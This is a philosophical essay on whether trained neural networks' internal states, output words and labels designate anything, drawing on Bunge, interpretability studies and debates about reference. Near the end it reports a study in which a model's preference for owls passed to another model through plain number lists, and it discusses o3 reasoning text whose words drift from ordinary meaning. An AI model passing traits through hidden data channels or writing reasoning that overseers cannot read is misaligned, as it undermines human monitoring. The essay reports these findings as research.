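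The comparison does not show what made the evolved network orderly, because the two searches differed in several ways at once, including human selection and the gradual growth of the evolved network. It also covers only tiny networks that each draw one image. As a hint that large models may have the same problem, the paper cites GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed each time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This is weak evidence about an old model, and Kumar and colleagues grant that such signs can fade as models grow, though they add that the underlying disorder might remain. By contrast, Gurnee and colleagues were struck by how clean the code for the character count was in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a far larger model that was also trained conventionally. They suggest that this may be because the model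 performs the task so well, but the conventionally trained network also drew the skull pixel-perfectly, so good performance cannot be the whole explanation.

The skulls do show that behaviour does not determine internal organisation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates this result in terms of interventions: two representations can produce the same outputs but respond differently when something inside them is changed. An interpretation map for the evolved network could assign one unit to the mouth. The trained network draws the mouth just as well, but it may have no single item to assign. Anyone who wants to say what internal states are about must therefore examine the states themselves, and may get different answers for two models whose outputs are indistinguishable.

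### Which presuppositions come under pressure

Presuppositions 3 and 7, that signs designate constructs by convention and that someone lays down the interpretation map, are harder to apply to learned representations because nobody designed them. Engineers agree on conventions for a language model's input and output, such as which number stands for which chunk of text, but not for the states in between. Researchers can write a map afterwards, but that map is their hypothesis about the network. This difficulty does not depend on distribution, since it also arises for the curve-detecting unit, which anyone can single out.

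Presupposition 2 is harder to apply to distributed representations because it assumes separate signs that can be counted and told apart from constructs. In the triangle code, one state can fit two inputs, and on the character curve there is no definite number of signs. Presupposition 4 is also harder to apply, because someone may already need the right role vectors to recover the parts of a proposition, and so its referents, from a distributed code. Design can remove this second difficulty. Smolensky's modeller, for example, knows the roles because he chose them.

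Neither property conflicts with presupposition 1, since cars and cities exist however a machine encodes them. The two properties also do not count directly against presuppositions 5 and 6, since something can vary with the world in an orderly and more or less accurate way without consisting of symbols, as the thermometer does. But Bunge reserves representation for constructs, and a column of mercury is not a construct.

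## Whether a trained network can have constructs

In Bunge's scheme, a sign designates a construct, so a network's internal state can designate something only if there is a construct for it to designate. That construct could be one people already have, such as the concept of Paris. More boldly, the network could have constructs of its own. Bunge denied that any computer could have them, for reasons that depend on his account of what constructs are.

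### Constructs as useful fictions

Constructs are awkward for a materialist because a concept has no mass or location. Closer To Truth's *Bunge's Emergent Materialism* quotes Bunge as calling himself "a materialist but not a physicalist". He held that everything real is material, but that physics alone cannot explain life, minds or societies. On this view, people thinking really exist, but the concepts and propositions they think about do not.

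Suppose that Anna in Oslo and Ben in Lima both think that 7 is a prime number. These are two processes in two brains, and they differ in many details. Bunge puts them in one class with every other process of thinking that 7 is prime, and ignores who has the thought and when. The proposition is this class. If t is a process of thinking and ~ means "is the same thought as", then the construct is

[t] = {t′ : t′ ~ t}.

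People then talk as if the proposition existed by itself. This fiction is useful because it lets mathematicians study what follows from a proposition without studying brains. In *Philosophical Semantics*, Romero reserves the word "property" for factual objects and says that constructs have "attributes", which suggests that people ascribe them. Similarly, he holds that some brain processes and statements are true or false, and that a proposition inherits its truth value from the statements people abstract it from.

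The definition depends heavily on the relation ~, which must be an equivalence relation to sort thoughts into classes. So if t ~ u and u ~ v, then t ~ v. It must also compare thoughts by their content. Anna may picture seven dots that won't form a rectangle, while Ben recalls a list he learned at school, and their neural activity may have little in common. We find out that they had the same thought by asking them. The definition therefore specifies what kind of item a construct is, but assumes that brain processes already have contents to compare.

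### The argument against machines

Bunge published his first papers on whether computers think in 1956 and returned to the question for decades. Budeguer (2025), in *¿Pueden pensar las computadoras?*, reconstructs his position. Applied to constructs, the argument runs as follows:

1. Mental processes are brain processes.
2. People abstract constructs from mental processes.
3. Software has meaning only for a brain that reads it.
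4. Therefore, a computer has no constructs of its own.

Bunge understood the first premise in terms of emergence. A system has an emergent property if none of its parts has it. For example, a gas has a temperature, but its molecules do not. Likewise, no single neuron thinks, but some plastic systems of neurons (those that can form new connections) do. One piece of evidence is that mental functions stop when the corresponding neural systems die. This is a good reason to think that human and animal minds depend on brains, but the argument needs the stronger claim that only a brain could have a mental process.

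In support of the stronger claim, Budeguer cites an argument from Martin Mahner, Bunge's co-author. Mahner argues that emergent properties depend lawfully on the properties of a system's parts, so not just any parts can produce a given emergent property. This seems right, since nobody can build a working heart out of sand. But engineers have built artificial hearts, and it likewise does not follow from Mahner's argument that neurons are the only parts that will do.

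Romero, although one of Bunge's main followers, disagrees with him here. He accepts that the mind is a set of activities and not a thing, as digestion is an activity of the stomach, but observes that machines already reproduce the functions of hearts, lungs and kidneys. He thinks that to have a mind, a machine would have to perform all the brain's cognitive functions, including perceiving, thinking, judging, remembering and being aware of itself. In 2018, he granted that some machines could perceive and remember, and some could even make decisions, though they still depended on human programming. He said he did not know whether machines would ever perform the remaining functions.

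Budeguer replies on Bunge's behalf that nobody can separate cognitive functions from the brain. He quotes Bunge as saying that the distinction between hardware and software does not apply to people, because mental processes are inseparable from the brain except by abstraction. That exception weakens the reply, because Bunge obtains constructs by abstraction. Bunge's definition of a construct already ignores which brain a thought occurs in, and he would need a further reason why it could not also ignore whether the thought occurs in a brain at all.

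Bunge opposed computationalism more broadly, the thesis that all mental processes are computations. In *Brain and computer*, Bunge (2010) describes it as a modern version of Descartes's picture of the mind as a reasoning engine, which overlooked motivation and emotion. Budeguer notes that Peter Slezak criticised some of Bunge's objections to it in 2012. Computationalists could accept that every human thought is a brain process, but add that its organisation, meaning how it arises from other processes and what it leads to, makes it the thought it is. Bunge and Mahner answer that an imitation is not the thing it imitates. This is true of a simulated storm, which produces no rain, but a program that imitates a chess player really does play chess. The dispute is over which of these cases thinking resembles, and the general point about imitation does not settle it.

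The third premise is more persuasive about program text than about trained networks. In a passage that Budeguer quotes, Bunge groups software with banknotes, sentences and diagrams, none of which works without a brain that understands it. His point fits the car dealership's stock list, in which 03 means blue only because the staff have a convention. It fits the internal activity of a trained network less well, because programmers wrote the training program but not the activity, which nobody reads in normal use.

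If a process had meaning only when somebody read it, Anna's thought about the number 7 would have no meaning, because nobody reads her neurons. Bunge must therefore allow that some processes have content without a reader. Any reason for limiting these to neural processes must come from the strong form of the first premise, and the argument ultimately depends on that premise.

### Rules and open-ended problems

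Budeguer also defends the empirical claim that computers cannot form new concepts, because they only carry out rules that people have given them. Bunge's reason was that formulating a problem does not follow rules, and nobody can program a computer to follow a rule that nobody knows.

The main example is inverse problems. Solving a direct problem means calculating the results of a known mechanism, while solving an inverse problem means finding the mechanism, or the values of its parameters, from known results. Doctors face inverse problems when they infer a disease from its symptoms, as do seismologists when they locate an earthquake's epicentre from its effects. An inverse problem may have no solution or infinitely many. Budeguer concludes that algorithms can deal only with direct problems and that solving inverse ones takes human invention. He thinks more powerful machines will not overcome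 this limit because it is one of method.

But training a neural network is an inverse problem by this definition. The data are the training examples and the parameters are the weights. The solution is not unique either, since the two networks draw the same skull. Mathematicians have standard algorithms for many inverse problems. Budeguer's citations on well-posed problems include *Numerical Methods for the Solution of Ill-Posed Problems*, a 1995 book by Andrei Tikhonov and others.

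Training by error correction has produced new algorithms, although he also says that no known algorithm can discover them. One is the method by which Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line, which no programmer wrote and which Gurnee and colleagues had to work out afterwards. A computer has also produced a new method in mathematics. In 2022 DeepMind's program AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices with 47 multiplications, in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. The best method known until then needed 49.

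The claim depends on an ambiguity in "rule". The engineers who train a network must know a rule for changing its weights, but they need not know any rule for the task the network learns. Budeguer could answer that the engineers deserve the credit, since he holds that the person using a calculator, not the calculator, solves the sum. That may be a sensible way to assign credit, but the claim would then no longer set a limit on what machines can produce.

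The failure of the empirical claim does not affect the semantic argument. A machine could produce a correct and original proof even if none of its internal states were about anything. Conversely, a system that followed simple, fixed rules might have states with content. Success or failure in mathematics therefore does not show whether a network has constructs.

### The state, the vector and the content

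Bunge's definition of a construct can be read more liberally than he reads it. If a construct is a class of equivalent processes, regardless of whose brain they occur in, then perhaps a class of equivalent states across many networks could also be a construct. Assessing this proposal requires distinguishing three things that the phrase "learned representation" covers.

The hardware state is the physical condition of the chips, and the activation vector is the construct researchers use to describe it. The content, if there is any, is whatever the hardware state is about, such as the city when a model processes the word "Paris".

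Researchers often describe one item in terms that apply to another. In Romero's vocabulary, a vector's length and direction are attributes, while a chip's voltages are properties. The statement that two states are at right angles is literally about two vectors.

Distinguishing the items also makes mistakes easier to locate. If a recording program saves numbers from the wrong layer, the vector misdescribes the state. If a researcher labels a state "Paris" when it is about capital cities in general, the label is wrong. If the text mentions Rome but the state is about Paris, the state misrepresents the text. Only this last mistake would be the network's own, and it is possible only if the state has a content, whereas researchers can misrecord or mislabel a state that is about nothing.

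The vector already groups hardware states into classes. If two data centres run the same model on the same text, the chips differ physically, but the vectors are the same apart from small rounding differences. This resembles the step from Anna's and Ben's brains to a single proposition, except that Anna's and Ben's processes are grouped by their content and the hardware states by the numbers that describe them. These numbers can't be used to group states across models, because models with different vectors can behave identically. The liberal reading therefore requires a way to compare states that have different vectors.

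### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and colleagues offered such a comparison in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), although their subject was not Bunge's theory. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain the method and criticise the conclusions that Huh and colleagues drew from it. The method does not compare vectors from different networks directly. It first measures, within each network, how similar the vectors for different inputs are to each other. A table of these similarities is called a kernel. If the measure of similarity is the dot product, then for a network f and inputs xᵢ and xⱼ,

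K_f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ).

Two networks are aligned to the extent that their kernels agree. Here is an invented example with three words:

| | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for "Paris" | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Vector for "Rome" | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Vector for "pasta" | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Similarity of "Paris" and "Rome" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Similarity of "Rome" and "pasta" | 0.6 | 0.6 |
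| Similarity of "Paris" and "pasta" | 0 | 0 |

The vectors do not even have the same number of entries, but the similarities are identical, so the alignment is perfect.

Huh and colleagues found that alignment increases as models become larger and score better on standard tests. This held across different architectures, and even across models that process different kinds of data. They proposed that models converge because there is one underlying reality, which any sufficiently capable model will learn to approximate. The hypothesis's name alludes to Plato's theory of Ideas.

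Landau and Keren allow that the vectors can be called representations in the engineering sense of encodings that a model can use. They also allow a modest reading of the hypothesis, on which different models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. They object to the stronger claim that the models are recovering the structure of reality. Huh and colleagues encourage this stronger reading by linking their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal how the world is.

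The objection is that alignment does not fix content. It draws on a problem that Jerry Fodor raised in 1987. Suppose an image model enters the same state when it receives a picture of a dog and when it receives a badly lit picture of a horse. The state might mean "dog", so that the model is wrong about the horse, or it might mean "dog or badly lit horse", so that the model has made no mistake. A second model that responds to the pictures in the same way will be perfectly aligned with the first on either interpretation. The same problem arises for language models. Two of them may place "Paris" close to "Rome" because their states are about cities, about words, or about which words tend to occur together in texts, and their kernels could be the same in all these cases.

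The extent of the alignment is also in doubt. Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues (2026) re-examined the evidence and proved that the number of possible chance correlations grows with model size. When they corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, though some more modest, local similarities remained. Landau and Keren take this to show that the problem about content has practical consequences. But a better statistical test would not solve that problem, because even alignment that is not due to chance is compatible with several contents.

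Alignment also cannot define constructs in Bunge's way, because it comes in degrees. Suppose two networks share their constructs if their alignment is at least 0.7. Network A might score 0.8 with B, and B might score 0.8 with C, while A and C score only 0.6. A would then share its constructs with B, and B with C, but A would not share them with C, so the relation is not an equivalence relation and does not sort networks into equivalence classes. Alignment also compares whole networks over a set of inputs, whereas a construct is a single concept, proposition or theory.

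The liberal reading therefore needs a relation that groups states by what they are about. Landau and Keren write that this would require researchers to identify which parts of a network carry content, how those parts contribute to success and failure at a task, and what they cause inside the model. They look for help in theories that tie content to function. If such a theory gave network states definite contents, Bunge's definition could group them as it groups human thoughts, unless one insists that only brains can think. We could ask Anna and Ben what their thoughts are about. We can ask a language model too, but its answer consists of output words whose meaning is itself in dispute.

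## Whether anything in a trained network designates

Designation, as Bunge describes it, requires a repeatable sign, a construct for the sign to express, and a rule or convention that links the two for somebody who uses the sign. A sign is repeatable if different marks or sounds can count as the same word.

In *Introduction to Semantics and Formalization of Logic*, the logician Rudolf Carnap distinguishes a sign-event, such as one printed letter "s" in one copy of a book, from a sign-design, the kind to which all such letters belong. Conventions attach to sign-designs. In Carnap's example of a convention, a linguist who wants to find out what "igloo" designates in an unstudied language has to observe that people habitually use the word when they intend to refer to a house. Carnap also writes that the German word "Rhein" designates the river itself, a relation that Bunge would call denotation.

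Four things might designate something: the words a language model outputs, its internal states, the labels researchers give those states, and the words in the reasoning text that some models produce before answering.

### Output words

The printed word "Paris" seems to easily meet the conditions for designation, because it recurs, people have a concept of Paris, and a convention among English speakers connects the word to the concept. But a mark that a program prints may not be an instance of the English word at all.

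Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants accidentally tracing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a logic student called Luke sending the same sentence in a text message. The ants' pattern means nothing. Luke's message makes a false claim about Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke's word "Peano" denotes Peano. Yet Luke knows of Peano only from one mistaken sentence he once read, and his belief fits Gödel better, so his beliefs cannot be what connects the name to Peano. Following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, Mandelkern and Linzen hold that the name's history connects them. Luke got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) presents the same view with "Paris", which is about Paris because of how people have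 used the name, whatever the speaker has in mind.

This view answers the common objection that language models receive only text, and that the arrangement of symbols does not determine what the symbols denote. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that it does not. But the people who wrote the training texts used "Peano" for Peano, so the word had a history before any model processed it. The model needs no more access to that history than Luke has. It does need to belong to the linguistic community, and Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have settled whether it does. They compare the model to Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and learns to exchange messages. They expect most people would accept that Izzy's words denote things he has never perceived. The comparison may be weaker than it seems, since people may count Izzy as a member of the community because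 he is human.

The historical view fits Bunge's scheme only if we adjust the scheme so that the construct linking the name to its bearer is the community's concept. If the construct were whatever Luke associates with "Peano", his word should denote Gödel.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that a word's history cannot determine its meaning without a speaker's intention. In their example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. They judge that she has said something false, even though her listeners would naturally take her to mean the other kind of bat. They conclude that her intention must determine which of the two words she used. They extend the point to words in general, because speakers always have to latch on to one set of conventions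 among many. A "boot" is footwear in Canada but can be part of a car in Britain. Even Kripke required that a person who picks up a name intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor.

Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this objection and reply that the intention need only be an implicit tendency to conform to the community's usage, which even a small child has. They leave open whether models can have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think models can't, because they process numbered chunks of text, and the chunk for "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same architecture can also process protein sequences, so nothing in it marks the data as language, and training rewards only predicting the next chunk.

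The argument about "bat" holds only for the first layer. Later layers add information from earlier words, so the state at "bat" can differ between a text about caves and a text about cricket. The goal of training also doesn't determine what kinds of internal state training produces. But a difference between two states is not in itself an intention, so these replies weaken the argument without refuting it.

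Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that a message has a public meaning even when that meaning differs from what the sender had in mind. Suppose a doctor wants to remind his child about a test at four o'clock but sends the message to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse then carries out a medical test at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. Stone and Stojnić add that critics of chatbots rely on such public meanings. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT about her essays in 2025, it produced quotations that were not in them. Nobody could call the quotations false unless the surrounding words had their ordinary meanings.

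The doctor example supports a weaker conclusion than they need, because the doctor did intend to write a meaningful English sentence to somebody. It shows that a message can mean something other than what its sender wanted to tell its recipient, but not that a message can have meaning with no intention behind it.

Bunge's scheme can avoid part of this dispute, because designation relates a sign to a construct, not a speaker to a message. The convention belongs to English speakers, and the people who read the output are using it. The scheme needs only some reason to count the printed marks as English words. Similar shape is not enough, because the ants' sentence also has the right shape, so the scheme needs a condition on how the marks were produced.

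### Borrowed meaning and new names

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) distinguishes derivative meaning from basic meaning. If a page of a biography falls into a malfunctioning photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the copy still denotes the poet, because the copy descends causally from what the biographer wrote. The copied word has derivative meaning. Only words produced by beings with beliefs, desires and intentions have basic meaning. The paper uses "bibliotechnism" for the view that language models are tools for passing on text, like libraries. If this view is right, all the meaning in a model's output is derivative.

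New sentences are an obvious difficulty, since there is no original to copy. Lederman and Mahowald approach it by considering simpler programs. One copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Its words have derivative meaning, but if it prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the order is an accident, and they judge that the result is not a sentence. Another program replaces the names in a sentence. It may print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of its input. A language model has to preserve more than grammar, since a grammatical sentence can be nonsense. They suggest that it preserves intelligibility. Models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would very probably produce gibberish.

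This condition distinguishes models from ants and supplies what Bunge's scheme lacked. Its weakness is that Lederman and Mahowald do not analyse intelligibility. Calling a sentence intelligible is close to calling it meaningful, so the account is better at identifying which outputs inherit meaning than at explaining how they inherit it.

Newly coined names are harder to treat as borrowed. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts under the new name. It produced "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet for the third estate, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The description fits Robespierre, but presumably no training text calls him Marion Starlight, so the name cannot have inherited its denotation. In a harder version of the task, the model draws a new picture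 out of typed characters and names its parts, so the named things are new too. Lederman and Mahowald assume that models can do this reliably and leave the testing to others.

Human intentions might still enter at some point, and they consider four:

- Human raters give feedback during training. But models without such feedback also seem to produce meaningful text.
- The creators may intend that whatever the model prints should count as language. But one team could build a model as a chatbot and another team could build the same model to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning. Stone and Stojnić add that designers of a railway announcement system decide which words will express which data, while nobody decides this for a chatbot.
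- The user may intend the new name to denote whoever the text describes. But a random process could have generated the prompt.
- Readers may supply the meaning. But they could do the same for letters that the wind blows into the sand. Lederman and Mahowald find this option the most promising of the four, provided that someone can exclude the wind.

Another possible explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to denote Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives this theory some credence should therefore take new names as some evidence that models have intentions, though the evidence is only as strong as their confidence in the theory.

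The new name's reference can also be explained without intentions. English has public conventions for introducing names, and under them a description in existing words can determine that "Marion Starlight" denotes Robespierre. This explanation works here because the description is accurate. If GPT-4 had got most of the facts wrong, the description might have fitted nobody, or might have fitted Danton. Luke's word denotes Peano although his belief fits Gödel. If a model's new name could likewise denote Robespierre despite a description that fits someone else, existing conventions would not explain it. Lederman and Mahowald's examples include no such case, which would better test whether the meaning is borrowed.

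### Internal states and the inner reader

The state a network enters when it processes the word "Paris" does worse than the printed word on every condition. It recurs only approximately, and in a distributed code it may be unclear where one sign ends and the next begins. Whether the network has constructs of its own is disputed. Most importantly, no community uses these states as signs. Nobody exchanges activation patterns in conversation, teaches them to newcomers or corrects people who get them wrong.

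Placing the user of signs inside the network leads either to an infinite regress or to a reader that isn't needed. Suppose that a component in a late layer reads an earlier state as a sign for the concept of Paris. The component must then apply a rule that links this kind of state with that concept. If the rule is itself an internal sign, something must read that sign too, which takes another rule and another reader, and so on without end. If the component applies the rule without reading anything, then part of the network can respond correctly without a reader, and there was no need to posit one. Philosophers call the same difficulty in theories of the mind the homunculus problem. If seeing required a little man inside the head to watch pictures, he would need another little man inside his own head.

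The usual reply is that later layers "consume" the states of earlier ones. Their weights turn one pattern of activity into the next, and no component has to understand anything. This ends the regress but gives up designation, which depends on convention. In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature and closes a switch. The switch consumes the bending, but no convention links them. The weights can't misapply a convention or refuse to follow it, as people can, because they only multiply the numbers they receive.

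A better version of the reply uses David Lewis's account of conventions (1969). For Lewis, a convention is one of several equally good ways for people to coordinate, such as driving on the left. Training likewise leaves early and late layers with one shared code out of many that would have worked. But Lewis's drivers keep left because they expect others to and prefer to match them, and layers have neither expectations nor preferences. The coordination between layers may still help make a state about something, even though it isn't a convention in Lewis's sense.

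### Labels on features

The labels researchers give to a network's features do designate. In 2024 a team at Anthropic reported a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when text or images concern the Golden Gate Bridge, and they labelled it with the bridge's name. The label is a repeatable English phrase, and the researchers have the relevant concepts and agree on how to use it. But labelling the feature does not make it a sign, just as printing "acid" on a packet of litmus paper does not make the colour red a word.

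Such labels are ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" sometimes for a component of the model and sometimes for a property of the input, and the Golden Gate Bridge is one of their examples. They recommend the philosophical distinction between a vehicle, the internal item that carries a content, and the content it carries. "Golden Gate Bridge" can be used to name the vehicle, here a direction in activation space. That use is a convention, and a serial number would work equally well. The label can also be used to state what the direction is about, which is a hypothesis that would be false if the direction were about San Francisco's tourist sights in general.

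### Directions tied to words

A newer method seems to leave the labelling to the model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Anthropic researchers match directions inside a model with entries in the model's own vocabulary. They call the method the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the internal state h_ℓ would change the final state, at the current position in the text and at later ones. They then average the result over positions and a thousand texts:

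J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ.

A fixed matrix, W_U, converts the final state into a score for each entry in the vocabulary (a word or chunk). Each row of the product W_U J_ℓ is therefore a vector for one entry. On average across contexts, moving the state along the vector for "spider" tends to make the model more likely to print "spider" now or later.

The experiments tested what these vectors do when the word does not appear in the text. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model continues with 8. The text never mentions spiders, but the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the state's components along the vectors for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the state unchanged, the model answered 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that have an unstated middle step. After the swap, the answer that fits the new concept ranked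 first in 70 per cent of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent on Claude Haiku 4.5.

One swap can also change the answers to several kinds of question. Swapping "France" for "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent. Across sixteen question types, which also covered months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

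Other tasks do not depend on these vectors. After the model had read a Spanish passage, swapping the "Spanish" vector for the "French" one changed the language it named when asked what the passage was written in, and changed its example of an author who wrote in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But with the same swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Similarly, no numbers appeared in the lens while the model was wrapping lines at the right width, although they did appear when the researchers asked for the number of characters. The network can thus use a quantity without any of the states that the lens ties to number words.

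A vector that leads to the word "spider" does not thereby designate the concept of a spider, even though the word does. The link from vector to word is a causal tendency that researchers measured, not a convention that anyone adopted or could change by agreement. Similarly, the finger movement that types a Q leads to a sign for the charge function but does not itself designate that function. The method produces a vector for every entry in the vocabulary, so the existence of a "spider" vector is not a discovery. The discoveries concern which vectors are active and what happens when researchers exchange them.

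Those exchanges show more than a tendency to print a word. Replacing "spider" with "ant" made the model answer 6, not "ant". In another test, the model had to give the Chinese antonym of "small", and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping their vectors for those of "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from the word for "big" to the word for "long". A direction that the method identifies through an English word can therefore affect an answer that contains no English words. This makes it more plausible that the state is about size than that it merely prepares the word "big". However, this is evidence about the state's content and does not establish a convention.

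Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that an implicit intention may consist in an internal representation that explains what a speaker says. The state that the lens labels "spider" at least has the right causal position for this, between question and answer. They could still reply that the state is about a word and its statistical neighbours, with no connection to animals, and the swaps do not rule this out.

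In its basic form, the method covers only single vocabulary entries, so a concept whose name takes several entries may have no vector. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, although *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face site, includes a small reproduction on an open model.

### Reasoning text and number strings

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before their answer. The words in these steps usually designate in the same way as other output words, because anyone who knows English can read them. But the steps serve mainly as further input to the same model. When training also rewards the final answer more than the wording of the steps, as it often does, little keeps the words to their ordinary use.

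In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published reasoning text from OpenAI's model o3. Words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" recur in it where their dictionary meanings make little sense. The theories of output words have different implications for these passages. If a word's history is enough to give it meaning, "overshadow" still has its English meaning, and the passages are nonsense made of meaningful words. Under Lederman and Mahowald's condition, the sentences would also lack meaning, to the extent that they are unintelligible.

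It is also possible that "overshadow" has acquired a new use. A linguist in Carnap's position would look for a pattern, such as the word regularly appearing just before the model abandons a plan. Such a pattern would help researchers predict what the model will do, but it would not be a convention. When a child misuses "overshadow", other speakers correct her, and their practice makes her use a mistake rather than a new meaning. If nobody corrects the model's reasoning text in this way, there may be no fact about whether an odd occurrence is an error or a new sense. Researchers could compile a glossary, but its conventions would be their own, as with feature labels.

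Number strings raise the opposite problem, because their conventional meaning is clear but the relevant information is not part of it. Cloud and colleagues (July 2025) instructed a model to love owls, had it generate lists of numbers, filtered out anything that was not a plain list, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60 per cent of its answers, up from 12 per cent before the training. The effect generally did not appear when the two models had different starting models.

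The numerals in these lists designate numbers. No rule makes them designate owls, and a reader who knew every convention of English and arithmetic could not find the preference in them. Cloud and colleagues attribute the transfer to the networks' common starting point. If two networks begin with the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output on any subject tends to move its weights closer to the other's overall. A shaky signature denotes the person who wrote it, and the shakiness carries information about an illness without denoting anything. The lists carry information about the first model's preference in much the same way.

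## What could fix the reference of a state that nobody interpreted

In the electric charge example, a theorist wrote down the interpretation map, but nobody writes one for the states inside a trained network. If these states are about anything, some other fact must connect them to it. Williams and colleagues call an account of such facts a theory of content. It should explain, for example, why a state represents cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers first sought such a theory for brains, since nobody wrote a map for neurons either. The connecting fact must not involve meaning, because it would be circular to explain what a brain state is about by what its owner means by it.

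Three kinds of theory have received most of the attention. On causal theories, a state is about whatever it reliably varies with. On functional theories, it is about whatever evolution or learning selected it to track. On structural theories, a set of states is about a set of things because relations among the states mirror relations among the things, and the system uses the match.

### The vector grounding problem

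Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990 with the example of someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every word leads only to other words, never to a thing. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises the same problem for networks, which compute with vectors instead of symbols. If a network learns only from text, it is unclear why any of its vectors should be about dogs and not just about the word "dog".

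They distinguish five relations that researchers call "grounding".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and something in the world | "dog" and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | a representation of a word and sensory or motor representations | "football" and the feel of kicking |
| Relational | a word and other words | "bachelor" and "unmarried" |
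| Communicative | two speakers' uses of a word | settling in conversation which dog they mean |
| Epistemic | a word and a store of information | a medical program looking up symptoms in its list of rules |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other four kinds of grounding connect representations with further representations and don't explain how any of these representations connects with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière make an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow. Referential grounding is close to Bunge's notion of reference, although it can start from an internal state instead of a construct. Relational grounding is closer to his notion of sense. His scheme therefore needs both, but in it, too, relations among words cannot supply reference.

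Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a grounded model understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that it makes error possible, because a state can be wrong about Warsaw only if it is about Warsaw.

### Causal theories

Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke. Fred Dretske made this idea precise in 1981. Leaving aside what the receiver already knows, a signal r carries the information that something is F only if

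P(it is F | r) = 1,

and the probability would be lower without the signal. The simplest causal theory equates what a state is about with what it carries information about.

A causal account of reference works best for units that respond to camera images. A curve detector in the image classifier InceptionV1 becomes active because the picture contains a curve, and the picture often contains a curve because light from a curved object reached a camera. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the similar example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges.

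For language models, the causal chain runs through people, who encounter dogs and then write about them. Word order can also carry information about the world, as when "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's actions in the order he performed them. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it because they have heard or read about it. In their view, a language model is a further link in this chain of testimony.

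Harnad disagrees in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings. He accepts that words can acquire meaning through other words but denies that all of them can. He cites research on dictionaries in which about a thousand words were enough to define all the rest. Those thousand need direct grounding, which he takes to be the ability to recognise and handle the things they name. Blind people can learn about colour from sighted people because they already have words grounded in their own experience, but a model trained only on text has no such words.

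Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this complete dependence on other people sets language models apart from humans. They reply that the dependence concerns how a state acquires its content and doesn't settle whether it has any. They and Harnad disagree partly because he is asking a different question, which is what words mean *to* a model. But his argument does weaken the uranium example, because people who learn about uranium from books have also seen metals and rocks.

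The main objection to causal theories is that a state varies with every link in the chain leading to it. Suppose it rains in Oslo, a reporter comes to believe it is raining and writes a sentence saying so, and a model reads the sentence and enters a certain state. Suppose also that her belief is right 95 per cent of the time and, independently, that her sentence matches her belief 95 per cent of the time. Both links then hold about 90 per cent of the time. The link from the sentence to the state is almost perfect, because the network's fixed weights produce the same state whenever it reads the same text. The state would therefore be about the sentence if the strongest correlation determined content, and about the rain, the belief and the sentence if any reliable correlation were enough. The link to the rain is even weaker in real texts, since people also write about past, absent and fictional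 rain.

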